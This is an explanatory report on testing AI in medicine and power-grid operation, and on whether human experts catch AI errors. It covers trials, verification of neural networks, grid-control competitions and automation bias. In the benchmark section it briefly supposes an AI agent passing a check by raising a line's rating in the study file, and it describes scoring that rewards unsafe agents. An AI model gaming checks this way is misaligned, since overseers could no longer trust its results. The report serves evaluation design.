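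Those raw rates are hard to compare because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, while at another only 90 of 675 did. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore doesn't show that the tool prevented treatment failures, though a modest benefit remains possible.

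The researchers planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic given how rarely treatment fails. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting a modest difference in those outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

The tool did improve the clinicians' recorded work. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the record contained an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher in the AI group. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed only 20% of the alerts fully and 57% partly. A model newer than GPT-4o would probably give better advice, but better advice won't help patients if clinicians don't follow it.

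An earlier review of a similar tool, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, found more harmful advice. Physicians examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. More than half of those recommendations ended up in the final record. In 8.0% of visits, the tool's advice fully removed a risk present in the clinician's own notes.

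Penda's staff had audited an early version of AI Consult that year and found no unsafe advice in 99 cases. If 7.8% of cases contained harmful advice, an audit of that size would find none about once in 3,000 attempts. Unless the tools or patients were very different, the two sets of reviewers must have defined harm differently. A safety figure for a language model therefore needs a definition of harm and, preferably, reviewers from outside the organization that uses the model.

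### Results for different patients and hospitals

Diagnostic systems tend to perform worse in outside tests than in their developers' own, but Epic's second sepsis model is an exception. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and Wong and colleagues found 0.82 to 0.92. By then, Epic had corrected the weaknesses in its definitions, and each hospital had adjusted the model to its own patients. Developers can therefore sometimes fix a drop in performance at new sites.

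The results conflict more on whether patients benefit. In both Sweden and Kenya, measures of clinicians' work clearly improved, but the evidence on patients' health was uncertain. The trials may have been too small to show a benefit, since bad outcomes are much rarer than errors. It may also be that many errors make no difference because the patient recovers anyway. Larger trials could distinguish between these explanations. Until then, a hospital can reasonably expect fewer errors from a tool like AI Consult, but it shouldn't assume that fewer patients will become seriously ill.

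Average results can also hide differences between groups of patients. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported screening had higher sensitivity across ages and breast densities. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). Sensitivity was higher with AI for invasive cancers, but not for cancers still confined to where they began.

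Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on the retinal software's sensitivity, but this is limited evidence that the software works equally well across racial groups. Black patients made up 28% of the people in the analysis, so perhaps 56 of the 198 with disease were Black. With so few cases, the sensitivity estimate for Black patients is uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, and the trial could easily have missed a real gap of that size. The main analysis also left out 73 people without usable results, 47% of whom were Black.

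The second sepsis model's accuracy seems to have depended more on the hospital than on the patient's demographic group. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with how common sepsis was, but the AUC differed by 0.10 between health systems. They advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. A large hospital can do this well, but one with 50 sepsis cases a year could estimate a sensitivity of 60% only to within about 14 percentage points. Small hospitals could combine their results if their patients are alike, but an average of Michigan's and MetroHealth's results would not be accurate for either.

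## How well can AI run a power grid, and how is that tested?

Hospitals can test diagnostic software on thousands of patients whose illnesses doctors have already confirmed. Grid operators have few blackouts to learn from and can't cause one as an experiment, so much of the evidence about AI on power grids comes from calculations and simulators. Developers depend more on this evidence the closer their system is to the controls.

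| Use | How people can check it | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand or battery charge | Compare the forecast with what happened | In everyday use |
| Sorting and explaining alarms | Compare the explanation with what engineers later find | Demonstrations |
| Screening for dangerous conditions | Compare the result with a conventional program's | Research and early planning tools |
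| Recommending actions | Simulate the action before taking it | Research prototypes |
| Controlling the grid directly | Let the controller run a simulated grid for many days | Research in simulators |

### From forecasts to actions

Forecasts are the easiest to test because they can be compared with what actually happens, whatever the operators do. The tools that ERCOT uses for batteries and large flexible customers update every hour. They cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps. The main forecast averages the results of several models, and a separate neural network produces another forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. An hourly forecast can be checked 8,760 times a year, so its average error soon becomes clear. But if only five days a year are dangerously hot, only 120 of those checks measure its accuracy when errors matter most.

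Utilities also use AI to forecast the weather and manage trees near their lines, according to Utility Dive. In September 2026, it reported that a New York audit of utilities' AI use saw a risk in "growing dependency." ERCOT's detector of unusual market prices was less advanced than its forecasts. It was still under development in August 2025, and staff relied on fixed rules that could leave errors undiscovered for more than six months.

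Alarm sorting is closer to control because it influences what operators look at first. One failed component can set off many alarms, and operators have to work out what caused them. A working group at CIGRE, an international association of power system engineers, studied AI partly as a remedy for this kind of data overload. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has put a demonstration tool called aLLarMa online. It combines a map of how the equipment is connected with a language model that explains the alarms. The early version covers a single substation, and EPRI also presents it as a way to train new operators. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi) describes another alarm dashboard, eGridGPT, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies.

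Most of the US government's new projects are for planning and decision support. They belong to the Genesis Mission, which brings together the 17 national laboratories to apply AI to science and energy. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects across all fields in the program's first year. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, lists grid operations, studies of new connections and real-time support for operators among the program's aims.

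The project closest to the control room is a proposed national AI platform for grid operators. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2026) is one of nine laboratories working on it. They plan to train the platform on control data, past disturbances and stress tests. Operators will then test how well it supports planning, forecasting and decisions. One task PNNL has in mind is reviewing market data, which operators may have as little as three hours to do. That is tight for a person, but it allows far more time for checking than operators have when a line is overloaded.

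Other projects are further from operations. Arizona State University leads one that will search thousands of scenarios of demand, technology and weather for the ones that most threaten reliability (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). PNNL (2026) also won an award in July for work on power system planning and operation. That round of funding is for finding and demonstrating promising approaches, so none of these awards is evidence that a tool works.

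Brookhaven Lab has $14.2 million over three years to build a model that can simulate, in 24 hours, 1 billion scenarios for adding new customers to the grid. Planners could rerun the few thousand most worrying scenarios in a conventional program to find the false alarms, but they couldn't recheck the hundreds of millions that the model rated as safe. If it wrongly cleared one scenario in a million, about 1,000 dangerous ones would go unnoticed. Software that clears mammograms without a radiologist has the same weakness.

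PJM concluded from its experiments that AI has enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight" (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

### Finding the cheapest safe plan

Much of the research on faster screening concerns optimal power flow, the problem of finding the cheapest way to run the power plants without breaking any limit. If plant *i* produces *p*ᵢ megawatts at a cost of *c*ᵢ dollars per megawatt-hour, the aim is to

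minimize *c*₁*p*₁ + *c*₂*p*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*p*ₙ

while meeting three conditions. Power has to balance at every bus, a point where lines, plants or customers connect. No line may carry more than its limit, given how the laws of physics divide the flow. And every plant has to stay between its minimum and maximum output.

The city supplied by two lines is a small version of this problem. Suppose the city needs *D* megawatts, somewhere between 60 and 120. Power from the far side of the lines costs $20 per MWh, local power costs $50, and the N-1 rule limits imports to 100 MW. The cheapest safe plan is to import everything up to 100 MW and produce the rest locally:

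local output = max(0, *D* − 100).

A grid with hundreds of plants has no such simple formula, so a conventional program has to search for the best plan and repeat the search whenever demand changes. The search takes longer when the plan must also work after the loss of any one component. ERCOT's program for this needs so much computing power that staff have to limit what they study in real time, and ERCOT lists machine learning as a possible way to study more.

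A neural network replaces the search with a fixed series of simple calculations. Developers solve many examples with a conventional program, then use them to train the network to calculate the plants' output directly from customers' demand. The network consists of units called neurons. In the type most often used here, each neuron multiplies its inputs by different weights, adds up the results, and replaces any negative total with zero. The "max" in the city's formula is the same operation, so one neuron could represent the city's best plan exactly if training produced the right numbers.

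Training rarely gets the numbers exactly right. Suppose the neuron learns max(0, *D* − 104) instead, and demand is below 100 MW in 98% of hours and above 104 MW in the rest. The plan is correct in 98% of hours and wrong by 4 MW in the others, so its average error is 0.08 MW. But in those other hours it imports 104 MW, which breaks the N-1 rule every time the rule affects the plan. It also costs $120 an hour less than the correct plan in those hours, so a developer who looked only at average error and cost might think it was excellent.

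### Proving the worst case

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to find the largest violation that such a network can produce over a range of inputs. In the single-neuron example, the neuron's output is zero when demand is 104 MW or less, so the city imports all the power it needs. When demand is higher, the neuron is active and imports stay at 104 MW. This proves that no demand between 60 and 120 MW, tested or not, can lead to imports above 104 MW, so the worst violation is exactly 4 MW.

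With more neurons there are more cases, but each is just as simple. Once every neuron's state (active or zero) is fixed, the network's output is a linear function of demand, and a computer can easily find the maximum. The networks that Venzke and colleagues built had 150 neurons, which allows 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁵, too many to try one by one. They instead wrote the task as a mixed-integer linear program, in which a 0-or-1 variable represents each neuron's state. Standard software for these programs can discard huge groups of combinations by showing that none contains a worse violation than one it has already found.

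The researchers let each customer load vary separately between 60% and 100% of its maximum and solved 100,000 examples for each test grid. They trained five networks per grid and averaged the results.

| Test grid | Average error in plants' output | Violation of a plant's limits, test average | Largest violation in all examples | Proven worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 0.07% | 0.7 MW | 51.9 MW | 270.6 MW |
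| 57 buses | 0.01% | 0.2 MW | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW |
| 118 buses | 0.31% | 8.2 MW | 149.4 MW | 997.8 MW |
| 300 buses | 0.90% | 15.3 MW | 474.5 MW | 3,658.5 MW |

On the 118-bus grid, networks with an average error of 0.31% could plan for a plant to run almost 1,000 MW outside its limits, nearly a quarter of the grid's maximum demand. The worst line overload was 510.8 MW, 33 times the largest in the examples. On the 57-bus grid, the method proved that no demand in the range could lead the networks to overload a line, which sampling could not have shown.

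One reason for the large violations is that a single plant on each grid makes up any difference between planned production and demand, so small errors elsewhere can add up there. In 18 of the 35 networks studied, the worst violation of any plant's limits occurred at that plant.

The worst cases also lay at the edges of the range, where many loads are at their highest or lowest together. Random examples almost never include such cases. If the 99 loads on the 118-bus grid vary independently, the chance that all of them are in the upper half of their range is about 1 in 10³⁰.

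The proven worst case may exaggerate the danger, because such combinations may never occur on a real grid either. A heat wave or a public holiday changes demand in many towns in the same direction, which rules out many combinations. But to correct for this, operators would have to say which combinations are impossible, and they have the least data on the unusual ones.

To reduce the problem, developers should train a network on a wider range of conditions than it will face in use. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range they checked from 60–100% of maximum load to 68–92%, the worst cases on three test grids fell to less than a fifth of their original size.

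The proof also has a gap, because the researchers saved computing time by fixing more than half of the neurons, each in the state it had held in every example. If one of these neurons can switch in an untested situation, the search skips that situation, and the true worst case could be larger than the reported one.

### Larger grids and real voltages

Venzke and colleagues simplified the problem by treating voltages as constant, so their guarantee doesn't cover voltage limits. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) dropped that simplification in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* and checked grids of up to 793 buses.

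The full equations are too complicated for the earlier method, so the researchers used a tool called αβ-CROWN. It encloses the network's output between two linear functions that a computer can bound quickly. If the upper function stays below a limit, the output must too. If it doesn't, the tool divides the problem into smaller parts, where the linear functions fit more closely, and tries again. The researchers used it to check whether the violation always stays below a chosen value, then raised or lowered that value depending on the result. If the tool ran out of time, they treated the value as unproven. This gives an upper bound on the violation, and the true worst case may be well below it.

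They also used a faster version of the same calculation during training to penalize the network for a high ceiling as well as for errors on the examples. The table shows the largest voltage violation for networks that predict the voltage at every bus. Violations are given as fractions of the rated voltage, so 0.1 means the voltage is beyond a limit by 10% of the rated voltage.

| Test grid | Ordinary training: largest in 5,000 tests | Ordinary training: proven ceiling | Worst-case training: largest in 5,000 tests | Worst-case training: proven ceiling |
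|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

For the 793-bus grid, the new training lowered the ceiling by a factor of about 150, even though the largest violation in the tests rose from 0.01 to 0.05. Someone who looked only at the tests would have chosen the network with the much weaker guarantee. Still, a ceiling of 0.35 is far too high for a control room, because operators normally keep voltages within several percent of the rated value. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling may need to be lowered before wide use.

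These networks are 6,780 to 60,397 times faster than a conventional program, but their answers don't fully satisfy the laws of physics. On the 793-bus grid, the version with worst-case training matched total demand to within about 1%, but matched demand at individual buses only 84.9% on average, down from 89.5% with ordinary training. The researchers also tested networks that predict only the plants' settings and leave the rest to a conventional power-flow program. Those plans balance supply and demand at every bus and are still 40 to 140 times faster to produce. But the method can't trace limits through the conventional program, so it gives no guarantee about line flows. Developers currently have to choose between a plan that is physically consistent and one whose limits they can fully check.

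For a single recommendation, the slower check with the power-flow program is probably good enough, because it shows whether that plan would overload a line. A guarantee over the whole range matters more when a controller has to act before anyone can run the check, or when no safe alternative is ready if the check fails.

Large grids are still hard to verify by formal proof, because real grids can have thousands of buses and the computation required rises quickly with size. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025), which concerns whether a grid stays stable after a disturbance, uses formal proof only for small systems and checks medium-sized ones on samples.

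The proofs also hold for only one layout of the grid. Losing a line changes the layout, and the 300-bus test grid has 411 lines, so a guarantee that covered the N-1 rule would need to hold for 411 more layouts. The proofs don't cover how quickly plants can change their output, which Giraud and colleagues leave for later work. If an engineer has entered the wrong rating for a line, the proof applies to the wrong limit.

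### Learning to run a simulated grid

Optimal power flow deals with one moment, but operators make a long series of decisions, each of which affects their later options. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of problem. The best-known tests are the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, which the French transmission company RTE started in 2019. Competitors train their controllers in a free simulator called Grid2Op, which *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes.

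The competitors' programs, called agents, can change how much the plants produce or how equipment is connected inside substations. A substation has metal bars to which its lines, plants and customers connect. Operators can connect everything to one bar or divide it between two, which changes the paths power can take and may relieve an overloaded line. This costs very little compared with running a more expensive plant, but the number of possible layouts makes it hard to choose one. The small grid in the 2019 competition had 14 buses, 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. If each of the 56 connections can go to either of two bars, there are about 4 trillion different layouts, although many would be useless or would cut off customers.

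*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes a competition that year in which AI agents ran a simulated power grid in five-minute steps over several simulated days. Agents were scored on the total spare capacity of all the lines. The seven best entries all beat the organizers' simple baselines. They used a mix of reinforcement learning, other machine learning, hand-written expert rules and search, and reinforcement learning did best. The winning agent first learned to imitate examples, so that it didn't have to start from random behavior, and then learned to estimate the long-term reward of each action.

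The 2020 competition used a much more complex grid. The winning team had won earlier contests on teaching simulated bodies to run and move, but its members knew nothing about power systems. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) presents this as encouraging, because the simulator had made the problem accessible to outsiders. But if a team could win without knowing how control rooms work, the competition can't have tested much of what operators know beyond what the simulator already contained.

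A high ranking is also weak evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose a score adds up the spare capacity on 20 lines. An agent that keeps every line at 60% of its limit gets 20 × 0.40 = 8. An agent that keeps 19 lines at 55% and one at 100% gets 19 × 0.45 = 8.55. The second agent ranks higher, but operators would prefer the first because it keeps every line below its limit.

A later contest, for neural networks that replace the simulator's calculations, had this problem with its scoring. Organizers combined scores for accuracy, agreement with physics, performance on unfamiliar cases and speed into a total. *Machine Learning for Physical Simulation Challenge Results and Retrospective Analysis* (2025) reports that the contest attracted 80 participants, but only 8 entries reached the final ranking on its website. The organizers removed two entries that had been optimized only for speed, one of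 which had ranked third with an accuracy score of zero. For a grid operator, a minimum score in each category would be safer than a total, since speed can't make up for wrong answers.

### Language models that do engineering studies

Language-model agents mostly leave the calculations to conventional programs and decide which programs to run, as an engineer would. *How Do Tool-Augmented LLM Agents Perform on Real-World Energy Analytics Tasks?* (2026) cites prototypes such as GridMind, for analysis and operations, and PowerChain, for studies of local distribution grids. Other prototypes, including the one in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment* (2026), assess how connecting a new plant or customer would affect the grid. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) is one of several new attempts to test such agents by running their work instead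 of only reading their answers.

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven steps that an agent has to complete in a typical study: inspecting the grid data, choosing tools, running simulations, finding the most dangerous failures, proposing permitted remedies, checking them and writing a report with evidence. If an agent got each step right 98% of the time, independently, it would complete the whole study correctly only 87% of the time.

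The benchmark limits how many checks an agent can run. This matters most when several components may fail together, because a grid with 1,000 components has 1,000 possible single failures but 499,500 possible pairs. An engineer or an agent has to judge which pairs are worth simulating. A hidden evaluator then redoes the calculations to check that the agent's proposals are physically valid, and scores the report. If the evaluator uses its own copy of the data, it would catch an agent that passed a check by raising a line's rating in the study file.

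Mylonas and colleagues found that agents differed in their ability to find the worst failures, in how well they supported their reports with evidence, and in clerical matters. The clerical differences included whether an agent spent its limited checks on the same case twice, entered data in the wrong format or formally submitted its report. A test that scored only the final answer would miss most of this. A correct answer without evidence is of limited use in a control room because the operator has to repeat the study before acting on it.

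These tests cover steady conditions and known grid data, so they resemble an engineer's office work more than emergency response. A good result would support using an agent to prepare studies more than using one to operate equipment.

### From the simulator to the control room

Grid2Op's default engine is based on pandapower, a program that calculates steady power flows, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021). It calculates where the power settles after each action, but not how it gets there. At 60 hertz, the current completes 18,000 cycles in one five-minute step, and some stability problems develop within a few cycles. An agent could therefore learn a switching action that looks harmless in the simulator but would cause dangerous swings in voltage or frequency on a real grid. Developers could add these effects by using a different engine with Grid2Op, but more detailed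 simulations run more slowly, so the agent would get less practice.

Rare events are harder to test because developers have to think of them before they can simulate them. An agent that runs a simulated grid for 1,000 days without a blackout could still have a true rate of about one blackout a year, by the rule of three. Running it for a million more days won't show how it would respond to an event that the simulator never produces, such as the loss of several lines while some sensors are failing.

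Operators also follow unwritten rules. They may avoid a particular circuit breaker because it sometimes sticks, or leave a substation alone while a crew is working nearby. A simulator with perfect breakers and no crews gives an agent no reason to do either. Developers can add these rules once they know about them, and the most direct way to find them is to have experienced operators watch the agent work and object when it breaks one.

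Trials with operators are therefore essential, but those for the national platform had not begun when PNNL described the plan in February 2026. Shadow mode, which works well for forecasts and diagnostic software, is less informative for a controller. Suppose the controller would have split a substation, but the operator turned down a power plant instead. Engineers can observe only the result of the operator's choice. They have to simulate the controller's action, which again means relying on the simulator they wanted to test.

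In a CIGRE paper by researchers, manufacturers and a grid company, Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026) propose introducing AI into grid operation in three stages: writing the requirements, developing the system offline, and running it online under supervision. Each stage has criteria for whether the system moves on or is stopped. Because the requirements come first, developers must say what would count as failure before they have results to defend.

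Their example is an AI system that chooses the settings for protective relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment. This is a sensible place to begin because the relays still act by fixed rules, and engineers can examine each proposed setting for as long as they need before it takes effect. If a controller changed the grid every five minutes, its supervisors would have to judge 288 decisions a day, with only minutes for each.

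## Can a human expert catch the machine's mistakes?

A person's approval adds safety only if the person has enough time to examine the output before it takes effect, some information that doesn't come from the AI, the skill to reach a different answer, and the authority to refuse. More of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. A supervisor who has five minutes for each of 288 decisions a day can approve every decision without evaluating it. A radiologist with an hour can't check a summary of a scan without seeing the scan, and one who has to justify refusals to a manager, but not approvals, will probably refuse too rarely.

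The time available varies enormously.

| Decision | Time available | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a screening mammogram | Days | Reread the images, compare them with earlier ones, ask a colleague |
| Responding to a sepsis alert | Usually an hour to a few hours | Examine the patient and order blood tests |
| Changing plants' output after the loss of a line | At most 30 minutes, under the policy in force in 2003 | Simulate the change and call the plants |
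| Stopping a cascade | Seconds to minutes | Very little, so relays act without approval |

Workload can leave an expert less time than the disease or the grid allows. A mammogram can wait for days, but a radiologist with a hundred to read may spend only a minute on each.

Independent information is harder to get in a control room than in a clinic. A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert can look at the patient, but operators can't look at the grid directly. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 140 US control centers process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds, while operators decide minute by minute. Operators therefore already work from a picture assembled by software, and an AI adviser would probably use the same one. If the state estimator is wrong, the adviser and the operator checking it may both make the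 same mistake.

### The arithmetic of a human checker

Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that a person corrects, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that the person wrongly overturns. The joint error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose the AI errs in 4% of cases and the person wrongly overturns 1% of its correct outputs. If the person catches half the errors, the joint error rate is 2% + 0.96%, or about 3%. If the person catches only a fifth of them, it is 3.2% + 0.96%, or about 4.2%, which is worse than the AI alone. The person has to catch more than 24% of the AI's errors to reduce the overall error rate.

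That minimum rises quickly as the AI improves. If the AI errs in 1% of cases and the person overturns 1% of its correct outputs, the person has to catch 99% of the errors to offset the ones they introduce. If the AI errs in 0.5% of cases, a person with the same overturn rate makes the results worse even if they catch every error. A doctor who improves a mediocre system's results can therefore worsen a good system's results while working just as carefully.

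The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but some are worse than others. Suppose 4 of the 40 errors in 1,000 outputs are gross ones, such as a large tumor reported as normal. A person who catches a fifth of the errors might catch all 4 of these and 4 minor ones. The total still rises from 40 to about 42, but the gross errors are gone, and most patients would accept that exchange.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, a language model that looks up medical sources and cites them. The physicians were right 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with CORA, but the published counts imply that CORA's own answers were right 87.5% of the time.

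CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians finished with a wrong answer in 67 of those, or 10%. With that 10% error rate, they would have had to catch 73% of CORA's errors to match its accuracy. In 61 of the 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and failed to switch to CORA's correct one. In only 17 cases, a physician gave up a right answer because CORA was wrong. Too little trust in CORA caused more wrong answers than too much, at least on exam-style questions with no patient to examine.

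### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes experts catch fewer of its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on this in diagnosis. Radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a finding is, after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. When the AI's rating was correct, they were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review.

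*Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, points out that the AI in that experiment was simulated and that 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. Few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Readers who see many bad suggestions may become suspicious, while those who see one a month may be less prepared for it.

Experience seems to protect readers better against some errors than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers looked for weak spots in the brain's arteries, and the AI sometimes marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Thirty readings per group is very few, however. A false mark also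 directs an expert to a spot they can judge, whereas they have no mark to examine when software misses a tumor.

Wrong AI advice can mislead clinicians despite warnings and training. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Those who got unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group without AI,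 so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Citations are supposed to help a doctor check an answer, and in Chanda and colleagues' experiment they often did. Physicians who started out wrong switched to CORA's correct answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. But when CORA was wrong, physicians who started out right were less likely to keep their answer if a citation seemed to support CORA's. They kept it in 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support CORA. A citation that the machine selected isn't fully independent information. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found CORA's answer persuasive may also have rated its citations more favorably, despite instructions to judge the two separately.

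Ordinary work habits can also weaken a check. In the rollout described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists still looked at every image, but before they opened an exam, the worklist showed them whether the AI had tagged it as normal. Some read all the "normal" exams one after another in the AI-supported viewer, then switched to other software for the rest.

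However, people don't always defer to machines, and can be more skeptical of them than of other people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it had come from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a human (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold, leaving the second readers more errors to correct.

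### Losing the skill to check

A person who relies on AI for months may also become worse at the task itself. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of exams in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

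Four Polish centers had introduced AI to help doctors detect adenomas during exams. The researchers compared 1,443 exams that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before the change and some after, as The Decoder reports. The adenoma detection rate in these exams fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after adjustment for factors including the patients' age and sex, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Rogelberg (2025) of Fortune that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

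It may not be the whole cause. The study was observational, so other changes at the centers during that period, such as in workload or in which patients had exams without AI, could explain some of the drop. The study involved one AI system and only highly experienced doctors. Trainees might lose less because they have less skill to lose, or they might never acquire the skill. The figures also cover only exams done without AI. With the AI on, the same doctors may have found as many adenomas as before, or more.

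Even so, a drop of this size would matter for oversight. The doctor has to notice what the AI misses, and if the doctor gets worse at this, the catch rate *c* falls after the hospital has approved the system. A trial in the first month of use would overstate how much protection the doctor provides in the second year.

### Awareness in the control room

Grid operators face a faster kind of loss. NERC warns that they can lose awareness of the system's condition when automation runs it. An operator who adjusts plants all day knows which lines are close to their limits and which plant is slow to respond, but one who watches software do it may know only that no alarm has sounded. If the software then fails or hands back control, it will probably do so under unusual conditions. The operator must find out what is happening before acting, which could use up much of the 30 minutes. NERC therefore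 wants human oversight that is not "in name only."

The 2003 blackout shows that experts can miss a machine's failure even when the software is simple. FirstEnergy's alarms had stopped working without warning, and its operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was normal. When a neighboring utility phoned about trouble on a line, the operators had independent information, but they saw nothing on their own screens that would have led them to act on it.

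Controlled experiments on AI advice are much rarer with grid operators than with doctors, so the rates at which doctors catch AI errors may not apply to operators. Operators might catch more errors because they train for emergencies and can check a plan with a conventional program, or fewer because they have less time and no patient to examine. Researchers could find out by mixing unsafe recommendations with safe ones in a training simulator and recording how many of each the operators reject and how long each decision takes.

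### People alone, AI alone and both together

Trials comparing physicians alone, AI alone, and physicians using AI have mostly used written medical cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians up to six difficult cases in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders, who didn't know which group each physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

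The physicians did not clearly save time either. They spent a median of 519 seconds on a case with GPT-4 and 565 seconds without it, and that difference could also be due to chance. If careful use of AI takes almost as long as working without it, a hospital that bought the AI to save time will be tempted to cut the time physicians spend checking its answers.

The result might mean that doctors can't benefit from a better machine, or that they had a poor way of working with it. A follow-up study, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), supports the second explanation. The researchers used the same cases but instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the physician's, point out where they disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other group answered first.

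| Test | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues: written cases, GPT-4 (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues: the same cases, customized GPT-4 (means) | 75% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the physician did | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues: dermatology questions, CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Everett and colleagues credit the customized workflow for the improvement over the earlier trial. This is plausible, but their physicians also used generative AI more often. About 39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. The AI alone scored highest in all three experiments, although its lead over physicians with AI was not statistically significant in the second.

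Members of the public are much worse at checking the machine's answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in a medical scenario, list the conditions they might have, and choose a course of action, from staying home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

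When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but people who used the models named one less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the group without the models. Using the models made no significant difference to whether people chose the right course of action.

In the transcripts, the models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message was incomplete. People then had to choose among the models' suggestions, 34% of which were correct. Of the conditions they finally listed, 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the suggestions at random. In one extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar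 words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

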